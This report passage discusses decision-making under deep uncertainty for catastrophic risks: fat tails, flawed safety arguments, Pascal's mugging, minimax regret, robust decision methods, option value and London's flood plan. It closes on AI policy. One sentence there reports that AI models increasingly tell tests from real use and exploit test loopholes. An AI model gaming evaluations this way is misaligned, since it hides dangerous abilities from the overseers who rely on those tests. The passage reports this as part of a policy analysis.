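Nordhaus also rightly points out that the theorem doesn't compare policies. If no policy could stop the largest asteroids, those asteroids should not affect the choice between policies, however much they add to the expected loss.

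Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, had already answered an earlier version of these arguments. He agreed that nobody would pay an infinite amount. An analyst can easily remove the infinity by cutting off the tail or capping losses, but the result may still be a very large number that depends on where the limit is set. Weitzman wanted economists to tell policymakers this openly and show how their conclusions change under different assumptions about extremes.

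Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, reviewed the dispute and found that only one line of criticism fully succeeds.

Some critics argued that the theorem is irrelevant to policy. In their view, an infinite value for the first unit of consumption sent to the future with certainty means only that people should send something, and they would normally stop well before giving up everything. Millner replies that this assumes people can transfer consumption to the future with certainty. If a catastrophe remains possible whatever they do, the expectation may be infinite under every policy.

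Other critics had argued that temperatures cannot have a fat tail at any given date, because the planet takes a long time to warm. Millner thinks they may be right about temperature but not about consumption. Standard models assume that people would still consume something even if the average temperature reached the boiling point of blood. If consumption can instead fall to zero at some finite temperature, the problem comes back.

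The successful criticism is about utility. If utility is bounded, so that even total ruin is only finitely bad, the expectation can be finite despite a fat tail, and events with small enough probabilities no longer affect which policy is best. The bound can still greatly affect estimates of how much a policy is worth. In one of Millner's examples, changing a parameter of the utility function from 0.001 to 1 changed the value of a sure future unit of consumption by a factor of about 100 million. Above 1, the parameter made little difference. Weitzman was therefore right that the bound can strongly affect the answer, but it doesn't always. Someone still has to decide how bad the end of civilisation would be, which Millner regards as partly an ethical question.

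### When the argument for safety is wrong

Experts sometimes do offer a precise and very small probability of disaster. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is only the probability of disaster if the experts' argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the total probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

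Suppose a report estimates the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the risk is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw therefore contributes a risk of one in a million, which is nearly all of the total risk and about a thousand times the report's estimate.

Serious mistakes in research are much more common than one in a billion. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Mistakes can occur in three places:

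- *The theory.* Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it.
- *The model.* In 1954 the Castle Bravo nuclear test released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because its designers had left out a reaction involving lithium-7.
- *The calculation.* NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 after one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

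Ord and colleagues applied this reasoning to particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened in New York, some people feared that it might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the Earth into more of itself. One safety analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year. Its argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that it contained a mistake.

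A second safety team made mistakes. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the team calculated that the risk was below 1 in 5,000 under one set of assumptions, and called this "a comfortable margin of error". The team revised its paper after the physicist Adrian Kent criticised it.

The RHIC safety case also had a subtler flaw. Physicists had argued that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth. In 2005, five years after RHIC began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noted that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because if it had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it. They corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the physicists' conclusion may well have been right.

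This shows why P(X | not A) is so important. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) suggests that the safety assessment of the Large Hadron Collider has roughly a 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, and that this largely determines the upper limit on the collider's risk. But a mistake in a safety argument does not by itself make a collider dangerous. In the one-in-a-billion example, if the risk given a flawed argument were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total risk would be only two in a billion. Ord and colleagues accept that people have very little idea what P(X | not A) should be for a collider.

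Ord and colleagues' method gives planners a useful test. Suppose a government would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running the Large Hadron Collider, and the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. With a world population of 6.5 billion, if the argument is flawed, the probability of a disaster that kills everyone would have to be below about 0.15%. They thought nobody should assume such a low figure without further argument.

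If an estimate of one in a billion is wrong, it is more likely to be too low than too high, because almost any other plausible value is higher. Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. Without any plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two possibilities cancel.

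Planners can reduce the risk from a flawed argument by finding independent arguments for the same conclusion. Physicists did this for black holes in the later safety case for the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any black holes would quickly evaporate, that stable ones would probably keep an electric charge, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Planners can also ask a separate team to look for mistakes. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, written in that spirit, calls even a one in a million chance of error "far from negligible" when the possible result is global catastrophe.

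Suppose the doubters' 0.12% in the worked example rests on a single argument, and that they would accept the worried group's 20% if that argument failed. If they think there is more than about an 8% chance that the argument is flawed, their overall probability is above the 1.67% threshold for preparing, and they should prepare. But they may already have allowed for mistakes when they settled on 0.12%, and another correction would then count the same doubt twice.

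### Pascal's mugging

If tiny probabilities can justify precautions, someone could exploit this by inventing enormous threats. Suppose a stranger tells an official to hand over 10 or suffer a loss of a thousand trillion. The official thinks there is a one in a trillion chance that the threat is genuine. The expected loss from refusing is 1,000, so an official who minimizes expected loss should pay. If the official's probability were lower, the stranger could name a larger loss.

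Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternity in heaven outweighs any finite reward. The official could refuse if the threat became less credible at least as fast as the threatened loss grew. That assumption is reasonable when the stranger can make the loss larger just by naming a bigger number, but it may not hold for every speculative danger. As in the dismal theorem, the result depends on whether the probability falls faster than the loss grows.

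Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every way of weighing tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs has consequences that are hard to accept. They imagine someone with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to replace it with a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999, then with one for a hundred years that works with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the reward by ten and makes it only 0.1% less likely, so each looks like a good deal. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and will almost certainly die that night.

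Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it accepts all the trades. A theory that refuses one of them is timid, because it lets a tiny fall in probability outweigh any increase in the reward. The remaining option is to deny that A must be better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C.

The same problem arises for losses. Under a reckless theory, a disaster that is certain to happen is always less bad than a tiny probability of some much larger one. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, uses "Fanaticism" for a similar view, which favours significant sacrifices to make an extreme disaster very slightly less likely.

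### What the ways out cost

One way to resist the mugger is to assume a limit to how bad an outcome can be. With bounded utility, increasing the threatened loss eventually makes almost no difference. But the limit also applies to real disasters. An official who considers one billion deaths almost as bad as an outcome can be would see little difference between a coin toss that might kill one billion people and one that might kill eight billion. The official might even prefer the second if it spared someone a mild illness when the coin landed the other way.

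Bounded utility also makes the value of an action depend on distant events that the action cannot affect. Beckstead and Thomas point out that if the universe already contains enough good lives to bring utility near its upper limit, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty would be almost worthless, even if all the other good lives were in remote galaxies.

Bounded utility does not eliminate bets on unlikely possibilities either. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost certain that life was also good in the past. If the historians are right, the world's total value is already near its upper bound, and helping everyone alive adds very little. A policy that helps only a few people, and only if the history books are fraudulent, could therefore be the better choice.

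Another response is to ignore probabilities below a cut-off. According to a summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, this protects people from Pascal's mugging. But in the simplest version, which risks people ignore depends on how they describe the outcomes. An official who ignores anything less likely than 1 in 100,000 should take a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flood seriously. If an engineer divides the flood into a thousand possible heights, each with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance, the official would ignore them all.

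Beckstead and Thomas fix this by adding up the probabilities of the most extreme outcomes before applying the cut-off. Their version ignores the best and worst ends of the distribution except to break ties. But tiny differences in probability still matter far too much near the cut-off. For example, an official who followed this rule would rather accept a chance of human extinction just below the cut-off than a chance of a single death just above it. The mugger could also succeed with a threat whose probability was slightly above the cut-off.

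Unlikely threats, such as the specific scenarios that Cowen thought improbable, can also add up. An official who applies the cut-off to each threat separately would ignore them all. Weitzman similarly criticises economists who treat small, imprecise probabilities as exactly zero.

Recklessness has its own problems, so these costs are not enough reason to accept it. The St Petersburg gamble offers a 1/2 chance of winning 2, a 1/4 chance of winning 4, a 1/8 chance of winning 8, and so on. If these prizes measure utility, the gamble's expected value is infinite, so whatever someone wins, they should prefer to trade it for another play. Beckstead and Thomas show that reckless theories lead to similar results even without the usual assumptions of expected utility theory.

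They also argue, from fairly weak assumptions, that a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite reward. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) proposes a number system that distinguishes between infinite values, so that a 50% chance of a St Petersburg gamble is worth half as much as the gamble itself. But in this system a small chance of eternity in heaven is still worth more than any finite reward.

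### Threats at 1% or more

The Pascal's mugging objection applies to a warning only if the possible loss is enormous and its probability is tiny. People sometimes raise it just because the loss is enormous. The worried group in the worked example thinks there is a 20% chance that the threat is real, which is higher than the chance of losing one round of Russian roulette. No sensible cut-off for ignoring small probabilities would exclude one that high, and a bound on utility would matter little unless the loss was close to the bound.

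Some published estimates for climate change are also well above 1%. *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor* (Frank 2017) reproduces 2015 figures that put the chance of more than 6°C of warming at 3% if greenhouse gases settled at the equivalent of 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and 11% at 700 parts per million. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey put the risk of a global catastrophe from AI at 2% or more. A critic may have good reasons to think these figures are too high, but has to argue against the estimates themselves.

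The correction that Ord and colleagues recommend hardly matters for larger estimates, since a small chance of error might raise an estimate from 10% to only 10.001%. A more serious flaw could move a 10% estimate in either direction, so the possibility of error does not clearly favour more caution.

A threat can also be likely while a particular precaution has only a tiny chance of preventing it. If a small donation reduces a 10% risk by one part in a billion, the donor is still betting on a tiny probability. Government policies usually have larger effects. In the worked example, Prepare reduces the probability of catastrophe by 12 percentage points on the worried group's estimate and by about 1 in 1,400 on the doubters'. Homeowners routinely insure against fires that are about that unlikely. The doubters can reject Prepare without a rule for ignoring small probabilities, because it costs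 more than they expect it to save.

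## Policies that hold up across many futures

Neither people who doubt the risk nor people who worry about it can prove their estimates, so an official who has to choose for both may want what analysts call a robust policy. Such a policy does acceptably well across many plausible futures, though it may not be the best in any of them. One way to look for a robust policy is to ask how far each option could fall short of the best option in each future.

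### Minimax regret

In decision theory, regret is the gap between an option's result in a given state of the world and the best result available in that state. The minimax regret rule, usually credited to Leonard Savage, picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

In the worked example, Restrict is the best policy if the threat is real, with an expected loss of 350. If the threat is not real, Wait is the best policy, with a loss of 0. Subtracting 350 from every loss in the first column and 0 from every loss in the second gives the regrets.

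| Policy | Regret if the threat is real | Regret if the threat is not real | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 650 | 0 | 650 |
| Prepare | 60 | 10 | 60 |
| Restrict | 0 | 300 | 300 |

The official should prepare. Prepare is not the best policy in either column, but it is close to the best in both.

An official who applied maximin to the same expected losses would restrict. Zachary (2016), in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, explains that regret has an advantage over maximin, because under maximin a single scenario in which every policy does badly can settle the choice, even if the policies hardly differ in that scenario. Suppose the official adds a third column for an unrelated war that would cause a loss of 5,000 whatever the government did about the threat. The war column contains the worst result for every policy, so an official using maximin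 would wait, because waiting adds nothing to the 5,000. The regrets in that column are only 0, 10 and 300, so an official using minimax regret would still prepare.

Like maximin, however, the rule ignores probabilities. The official would keep choosing Prepare until its price rose from 10 to 250, because its maximum regret would stay below Restrict's until then, although even the worried would pay no more than 120 for it.

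Infrastructure planners use the rule under the name "least worst regret". When Zachary wrote *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022), it was the basis for deciding how much electricity capacity Great Britain should buy several years ahead. The paper says planners like the rule because it directs their attention to the worst outcome and doesn't require probabilities. *The Scenario Culture* (2019) treats the lack of probabilities as a fault, and adds that sparing decision-makers discomfort is a poor basis for a decision.

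### An option that nobody chooses

The more serious problem with minimax regret arises when the set of available policies changes. Suppose someone proposes a fourth policy, a Ban, which has an expected loss of 50 if the threat is real but forgoes benefits worth 900 if it is not. The lowest available expected loss if the threat is real then falls from 350 to 50.

| Policy | Regret if the threat is real | Regret if the threat is not real | Maximum regret |
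|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 950 | 0 | 950 |
| Prepare | 360 | 10 | 360 |
| Restrict | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Ban | 0 | 900 | 900 |

The official should now choose Restrict over Prepare, even though the losses from both are the same as before and nobody has chosen the Ban. Zachary calls this kind of dependence on an unchosen option "somewhat illogical".

A policy's regret depends on which alternatives were available, and this dependence can be defended. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND prefer regret because decision-makers want strategies that will not look foolish afterwards compared with the alternatives they had. If the catastrophe happened and the government had only prepared for it, people could reasonably ask why it had not imposed a ban, but only if a ban had been possible. A new option can also be evidence about the threat, for example that it is easier to control than anyone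 had thought.

The second defence doesn't apply here, because the expected losses of the other three policies stayed the same. The first explains how officials avoid blame better than it explains how they should protect the public, who are harmed by a policy's losses and not by how those losses compare with another policy's. It also gives people who favour Restrict a reason to propose an extreme ban that they don't want.

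The result is also suspect because, with the Ban available, minimax regret recommends Restrict, which does not minimise expected loss at any probability. Someone who minimises expected loss should wait if the probability is below 1.67%, prepare if it is between 1.67% and about 71%, and ban if it is higher.

The trouble comes from combining regret with the worst case. Averaging regrets by probability ranks the policies the same way as expected loss, because calculating regret subtracts the same amount from every policy in a column. For the worried, the expected regrets on the original menu are 130 for Wait, 20 for Prepare and 240 for Restrict, each 70 less than the corresponding expected losses of 200, 90 and 310. The gaps between the policies are therefore the same by either measure, and adding a Ban would not change them.

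### Robust Decision Making

Two columns are too few for most real decisions. Around the turn of the millennium, researchers at RAND developed a method called Robust Decision Making, which uses computers to test policies against hundreds or thousands of futures. It usually goes through these steps:

1. Analysts and the people with a stake in the decision agree on what they want to achieve. The analysts then build a model that connects policies and uncertain conditions to results.
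2. They list some candidate policies.
3. They run each policy through many simulated futures, each with a different combination of values for the uncertain quantities.
4. In each future, they calculate every policy's regret or check whether the policy meets a fixed target.
5. They search the results for the conditions that best separate the futures where a policy fails from those where it succeeds.
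6. They revise the policies or add new ones, and test them again.

The worked example can illustrate the fifth step. Suppose the government wants to keep regret below 100, and the analysts vary the cost of the catastrophe. If the threat is real, Prepare's regret is 60 when the catastrophe costs 1,000 and 410 when it costs 2,000. It passes 100 when the catastrophe costs about 1,114. The analysts can also keep the cost at 1,000 and vary how well Prepare works. Regret then passes 100 when the chance of catastrophe under Prepare rises from 40% to 44%. Officials now know that Prepare only just meets the target, and they know which two numbers to ask experts about. They could also look for a version of Prepare that holds up in worse conditions.

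In the usual approach, called "predict-then-act", experts first agree on a forecast and then work out the best policy for it. In Robust Decision Making, analysts start with the policies and look for the conditions under which each would fail. This is useful when people disagree about the forecast, since they may be able to agree on a policy without settling who is right.

### Carbon taxes and technology subsidies

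In an early application to climate policy, *Carrots and sticks for new technology*, Robalino and Lempert (2000) asked when it makes sense to combine a carbon tax with subsidies for clean technology. Economists usually regard a carbon tax as the most efficient way to cut emissions, but governments also like subsidies, which are more popular and have a mixed record.

One model of a world economy simulates many producers choosing among energy technologies with high, medium and low emissions. The producers weigh cost against performance differently. They are unsure how well a new technology will work for them, and they learn by asking others who have used it. The technology may also become cheaper as more of them adopt it. An early adopter can therefore help the other producers, which is the main argument for a subsidy.

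The model had more than 40 parameters, many of them poorly known. Robalino and Lempert searched for combinations of values that fitted what was known about the world. Each had to reproduce the energy market shares and carbon emissions of 1995, and no new technology could take less than 20 years to grow from 1% to 50% of the market. They found 1,611 combinations that all matched the recent past but led to annual carbon emissions ranging from 1 billion to over 30 billion tonnes during the next century.

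Nobody can take in 40 dimensions at once, so Robalino and Lempert narrowed them to five. Four strongly affected the spread of low-emission technology:

- how fast its cost falls as more people use it;
- how much producers learn from one another;
- how strongly they dislike risk;
- how much their preferences vary.

The fifth was the damage from climate change. Robalino and Lempert varied these five, held the rest at their average values, and compared three policies: a carbon tax, a subsidy, and both together. They measured regret in lost economic output between 1995 and 2045.

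The tax alone did best when producers were similar, learned little from one another and gained little from wider use of the technology, roughly as simple economic theory assumes. When these effects were larger, the combination did best. The subsidy alone was never a good response. Robalino and Lempert then calculated that a government would prefer the combination if the probability of the larger effects was above about one in three. This is a threshold probability like those in the worked example, but it comes from a much more complex model.

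The final check was a search of about 5,000 further combinations for cases that contradicted the conclusion. The tax alone was also the better policy when producers did not learn at all, when they learned little and had identical preferences, and when energy costs had no effect on economic growth. In some other cases the results varied too much to tell which policy was better.

A search like this can find weaknesses within a model, but every future it tests uses the same equations. Robalino and Lempert admit that their account of how producers learn is almost certainly a poor picture of real networks. They also say that an earlier version, in which damage depended on each year's emissions instead of the total carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, was less favourable to the combined policy. Running the original model more times would not have revealed that changing this one equation shifts the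 result.

### What counts as good enough

People who use Robust Decision Making often choose among policies by a rule called robust satisficing. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso define it in *What Makes A Good Decision?* (2011) as asking what outcome would be good enough, then choosing the option that produces such an outcome in the widest set of circumstances. They propose it as a replacement for maximising expected utility when probabilities are too uncertain to trust.

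In the worked example, an official could set a limit on expected loss and see how high the probability of a real threat can go before each policy exceeds it.

| Highest acceptable expected loss | Wait is good enough | Prepare is good enough | Restrict is good enough | Most robust policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Up to 1.5% | Up to 1.25% | Never | Wait |
| 100 | Up to 10% | Up to 22.5% | Never | Prepare |
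| 400 | Up to 40% | Up to 97.5% | Always | Restrict |

With a limit of 100, Prepare is good enough over the whole range from the doubters' 0.12% to the worried group's 20%. But the official can get any of the three policies by changing the limit, so someone has to justify the limit chosen. A legal standard or a budget may provide a natural limit for a reservoir or a flood wall, but there may be no natural limit for a catastrophe without precedent.

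The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, raise two challenges to robust satisficing. The first is that it may depend on the probabilities it is supposed to do without. At a limit of 100, we can compare Wait and Prepare without counting futures, because Prepare is good enough at every probability where Wait is. But policies usually fail in different futures. A flood wall does well if the climate becomes wetter, and a reservoir if it becomes drier. If 700 of 1,000 simulated futures are wet, the wall does well in more of them, but this is a reason to build it only if the 1,000 futures are a fair sample of what might happen. Another team could have simulated 700 dry futures and recommended the reservoir. Counting the futures equally amounts to treating them as equally likely.

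To calculate the odds of 1 to 2, Robalino and Lempert summarised four of their key parameters in an index with six settings. They varied the probability of one setting and divided the remaining probability equally among the other five. Unequal shares could have produced different odds.

Mogensen and Thorstad offer a partial reply for people who count probability distributions instead of futures. Many philosophers think that no single distribution in an imprecise range is the correct one. If they are right, the fraction of distributions under which a policy does well can't be the probability that it does well under the correct one. The reply doesn't work for futures, because exactly one of them will happen. It is also awkward for researchers who describe the probabilities as "unknown", because that word suggests that there is a correct distribution.

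The second challenge is to explain why anyone should settle for "good enough" when something better is available. The economist Herbert Simon, who introduced satisficing, had a good answer for people who meet their options one at a time, such as someone looking for a flat, who can save time by taking the first acceptable one. But an official comparing three finished policies has no search to shorten. Taken literally, the rule might even permit choosing a climate policy that meets its targets in enough futures when another policy would cut both emissions and costs further in every future. To avoid this, Mogensen and Thorstad suggest using robust satisficing as a first test, then discarding any policy that another beats in every future.

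They also compare the rule with a form of voting in which each plausible probability distribution can approve every policy that is good enough. If each could vote only for the policy it ranks first, similar policies could split the vote. A carbon tax with 40% support would lose to a mix of tax and subsidy with 60%, but it would win if the mix came in two versions with 30% each. Under approval voting, each version of the mix can keep most of the 60%.

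This works only if "good enough" means a fixed standard. Researchers often define it by regret, which brings back the problem with the Ban. If regret up to 100 is acceptable, Prepare passes in both columns of the original table. Once someone proposes the Ban, Prepare's regret if the threat is real rises to 360, and it fails. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend a fixed standard, especially for catastrophes. If no policy could prevent a runaway greenhouse effect from making the planet uninhabitable, every policy would have a regret of zero, even though the outcome would be a catastrophe.

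The comparison with voting shows only that robust satisficing is better than one alternative. Other voting methods use full rankings and need no standard of "good enough". Mogensen and Thorstad regard this as the strongest remaining obstacle to justifying robust satisficing.

Both challenges have less force against Robust Decision Making as a whole. Its developers often present it as a way to reduce a complicated problem to a few trade-offs, which people then judge for themselves. Helgeson similarly argues that such methods contribute mainly by helping people structure a decision before they choose. An analyst can report that a reservoir fails if rainfall drops by a fifth without counting futures, but the difficulty arises if the analyst adds that the reservoir succeeds in 80% of them.

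### Does the method improve decisions?

Governments have used Robust Decision Making in some large projects. The US Bureau of Reclamation worked with seven states to find ways to make the Colorado River Basin's water supplies less vulnerable, and Costa Rica used the method to evaluate its pledge under the Paris climate agreement. Both examples come from *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024), a history of how the panel has adopted such ideas.

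It is much harder to show that governments decided better as a result. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that the method is too young to have a suitable track record, since it is meant for policies whose effects take decades to appear. Evidence that forecasts often fail doesn't favor this method over any other alternative to forecasting. Researchers have run some laboratory and field tests of the method's tools, but nobody can observe what the Colorado Basin states would have done without it.

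The IPCC is more positive. In its sixth assessment, published in 2021 and 2022, it stated with "high confidence" that methods for deep uncertainty were helping people to make timely decisions and avoid foreseeable harm. The panel bases its confidence ratings on the amount and quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. The statement deserves some weight, but it covers a whole family of methods and does not show that Robust Decision Making outperforms the others or a careful expected-loss analysis.

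The panel applies these ideas most clearly to sea level. Scientists understand some causes of sea-level rise well enough to give a likely range, but they know far less about whether parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could collapse quickly. In its sixth assessment, the panel gave the likely range and, separately, described how high the sea could rise if the poorly understood processes occurred, without saying how probable that was. Its adaptation experts then used the higher figures to test coastal plans. The panel also showed when the sea might reach a given height, which is often more useful for judging how long a sea wall will last.

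Omitting the high figures because nobody could attach a probability to them would have encouraged planners to treat them as impossible. But a stated probability can also be too imprecise to help. The panel uses "extremely unlikely" for anything from 0% to 5%, and flood managers might respond quite differently to a 1% chance than to a 5% chance. In the worked example, the threshold between Wait and Prepare lies inside that range.

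### Who decides which futures are plausible?

The results of any method that tests policies against a set of futures depend on which futures people include. For minimax regret, Zachary proved that two extreme scenarios determine the answer when planners are choosing an amount of something and the cost of a mistake grows at least in proportion to its size. Changing the other scenarios makes no difference unless one of them becomes more extreme than those two.

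Suppose each gigawatt of electricity capacity a country buys but doesn't need costs 1, and each gigawatt it needs but lacks costs 3. If the lowest demand scenario is 50 gigawatts and the highest is 60, planners using minimax regret would buy 57.5, where the regret is 7.5 in both scenarios. They can add a dozen scenarios in between without changing this. But if one adviser persuades them to include a scenario of 64 gigawatts, the amount to buy under the same rule rises to 60.5.

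Whoever decides which extremes to include therefore largely determines the policy. In the worked example, if doubters succeeded in excluding "the threat is real" as implausible, only one column would remain and every rule would favour Wait. If they agreed to include it, minimax regret would favour Prepare, even if they still thought its probability was 0.12%.

History can help settle what is plausible. Robalino and Lempert, for example, rejected any combination of parameters that failed to reproduce the energy market of 1995. Plausibility is harder to settle for a threat that has no record. They also limited how fast technologies can spread, which was reasonable for power stations, but a similar limit in a study of AI would exclude the sudden break with the past that worries some people most. Those people would object that the limit assumed the answer, even though skeptics would consider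 it common sense.

Testing a policy against a future does not require believing that the future is likely. Analysts who use these methods generally leave probabilities until the end, when people are ready to choose. As long as the final choice does not rest on the worst case alone, the doubters can include the catastrophic futures in the test, see that Wait fails in them, and still reject Prepare because they think those futures are too improbable to justify its cost.

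The test may also lead to a policy that both groups prefer to waiting. Suppose the analysts design a cheaper version of Prepare that costs 0.5 and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 1 to 0.5 if the threat is real. The doubters expect a loss of 1.1 from it, slightly less than the 1.2 they expect from Wait. The worried expect a loss of 100.5, which is more than the 90 they expect from Prepare but far less than the 200 they expect from Wait. Both groups could support this policy without agreeing about the threat. If the analysts can't find such a policy, the two groups still disagree about whether the probability is above 1.67%.

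## Acting now or waiting for evidence

When people disagree about a threat, officials can sometimes put off the expensive part of the decision until they know more. So far in this report, the Wait option has meant doing nothing, without any prospect of learning more. If evidence is on its way, waiting also lets the government make a better-informed choice later, and economists have worked out what that is worth.

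### The value of keeping a choice open

Suppose a government can dam a valley and gain 60. The untouched valley is worth either 100 or nothing, with equal probability, and a survey next year will show which. A government that must decide today should build, because the untouched valley is worth only 50 on average. But a government that waits for the survey can keep the valley if it is worth 100 and build the dam if it is worth nothing. It then gains 80 on average, 20 more than from building today, so keeping the choice open is worth 20. The government should wait unless a year's delay costs more than that.

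Waiting is valuable only because the dam is permanent. If the government could remove the dam and restore the valley for free, it could build now and undo the decision if the survey showed it was a mistake.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published this argument in 1974, and Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year. Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are not averse to risk. Arrow and Fisher were thinking about development that permanently damages the environment. *Exploring cost-benefit analysis of research, development and innovation infrastructures* (2016) recounts that they accepted that the idea applies to any decision affected by uncertainty, new information and irreversibility. Economists call the 20 in this example quasi-option value, or often just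 option value.

### Irreversible disasters and irreversible precautions

Option value can favour either acting early or waiting. A country that keeps burning coal adds carbon dioxide that will stay in the atmosphere for centuries, which is a reason to cut emissions early. But if warming turns out to be mild, the country can't recover the money it spent on wind farms and power lines, which is a reason to delay. A textbook treatment in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) finds that waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly. Early action becomes more valuable if they learn slowly and the climate could soon pass a tipping point.

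Whether people who expect to learn more should be more cautious in the meantime depends on their preferences and on the kind of evidence they expect. *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2009) shows that they should be more cautious for every kind of evidence only if their preferences belong to a fairly restricted class.

In the worked example, Restrict costs 300 even if the threat is not real. Officials might recover part of the 300 by lifting the restriction once they learned that there was no threat. By the worried group's estimate, they would have to recover about 92% of it for restricting now to be as good as preparing. Few restrictions on a whole industry are likely to be that reversible, because a government can repeal a ban in a day, but by then firms may have closed and skilled workers may have left.

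### How long can the government afford to wait?

Suppose that waiting eventually reveals whether the threat is real. If it is, there is a probability q that disaster strikes before anyone finds out, which costs 1,000. Otherwise the government learns the truth in time and adopts Restrict, with an expected loss of 350. The expected loss from waiting is

p × [1,000q + 350(1 − q)] = p(350 + 650q)

and the expected loss from preparing now is still 10 + 400p. Waiting is better if q is below 1/13 + 1/(65p).

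| Probability that the threat is real (p) | Waiting is better than preparing if q is below |
|---|---|
| 0.12% (the doubters) | Any value |
| 2% | 85% |
| 5% | 38% |
| 20% (the worried) | 15% |
| 50% | 11% |

The worried should now wait if they expect good warning. With q at 10%, their expected loss is 83 if they wait and 90 if they prepare. With q at 30%, their expected loss from waiting rises to 109, so they should prepare. Someone who gives the threat only a 5% chance but expects almost no warning should also prepare, while someone who gives it a 20% chance but expects plenty of warning should wait. Two people can therefore agree about p and still disagree about policy, and asking them how much warning they expect may be more useful than asking how likely they think the threat is.

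The calculation assumes that a government that prepares now can't upgrade to Restrict later. Allowing the upgrade makes preparing a little more attractive. If preparation also reduces the chance of an early disaster to 40% of what it would have been, the worried should wait only if q is below about 13%, instead of 15%. The calculation also favors waiting by assuming that the evidence is conclusive when it comes and that the government acts on it at once.

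### Triggers for London's flood defences

Planners can make waiting safer by deciding in advance what to watch for and how they will respond. In an approach called adaptive pathways, they set out several possible sequences of measures, then choose signposts (quantities to monitor) and triggers (the values at which they will start the next measure). They also do enough groundwork to have that measure ready in time.

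The Environment Agency's Thames Estuary 2100 plan, published in 2012, is one of the best-known examples of a policy designed to change as evidence arrives. London depends on the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates that closes against high tides. The plan assumed that the sea would rise by about 90 centimetres by 2100, but it included options for a rise in extreme water levels of up to 2.7 metres. The agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the flood walls and how often the barrier closes, instead of choosing one defence for the whole century.

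One trigger is how often the barrier closes. The agency treats about 50 closures a year as the most the barrier can sustain, because engineers need time to maintain the gates. Raising the river walls upstream would allow higher tides to pass safely, so the barrier would close less often. The original plan set a deadline of 2065 for raising the walls, and the agency's 2023 update brought this forward to 2050.

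The largest decision is whether to improve the barrier or replace it. The agency plans to choose by 2040 and wants the chosen option working by 2070. The thirty-year gap is realistic, since the present barrier began operating in 1982, nearly thirty years after the 1953 flood that prompted it. If planners waited until the old barrier was inadequate before designing another, they would be decades late.

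Even this trigger needs interpretation. The barrier closed 50 times in the winter of 2013–14, mostly because heavy rain had swollen the river, but fewer than ten times the next winter. A planner who counted only the first winter would have concluded that the barrier had reached its limit, which an average over several years would not have supported. Still, the plan has advantages that many others lack. The sea rises slowly, people can measure it with little dispute, and engineers know how to build a wall.

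### The evidence dilemma in AI

AI lacks most of these advantages. Over 100 experts helped to write the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment chaired by the computer scientist Bengio. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence.

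In the worked example, fast progress and slow evidence both increase q. Bengio and colleagues also report that AI models have become better at telling tests from real use, and that they exploit loopholes in the tests. Dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release, so more testing may not reduce q as much as officials hope. The first half of the dilemma is also serious, because a useless rule can be hard to repeal and may take the place of a better one. The assessment doesn't recommend a policy.

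### If-then commitments

One proposal for dealing with the dilemma resembles the Thames plan. Holden Karnofsky described it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). A developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model if the protections are not ready.

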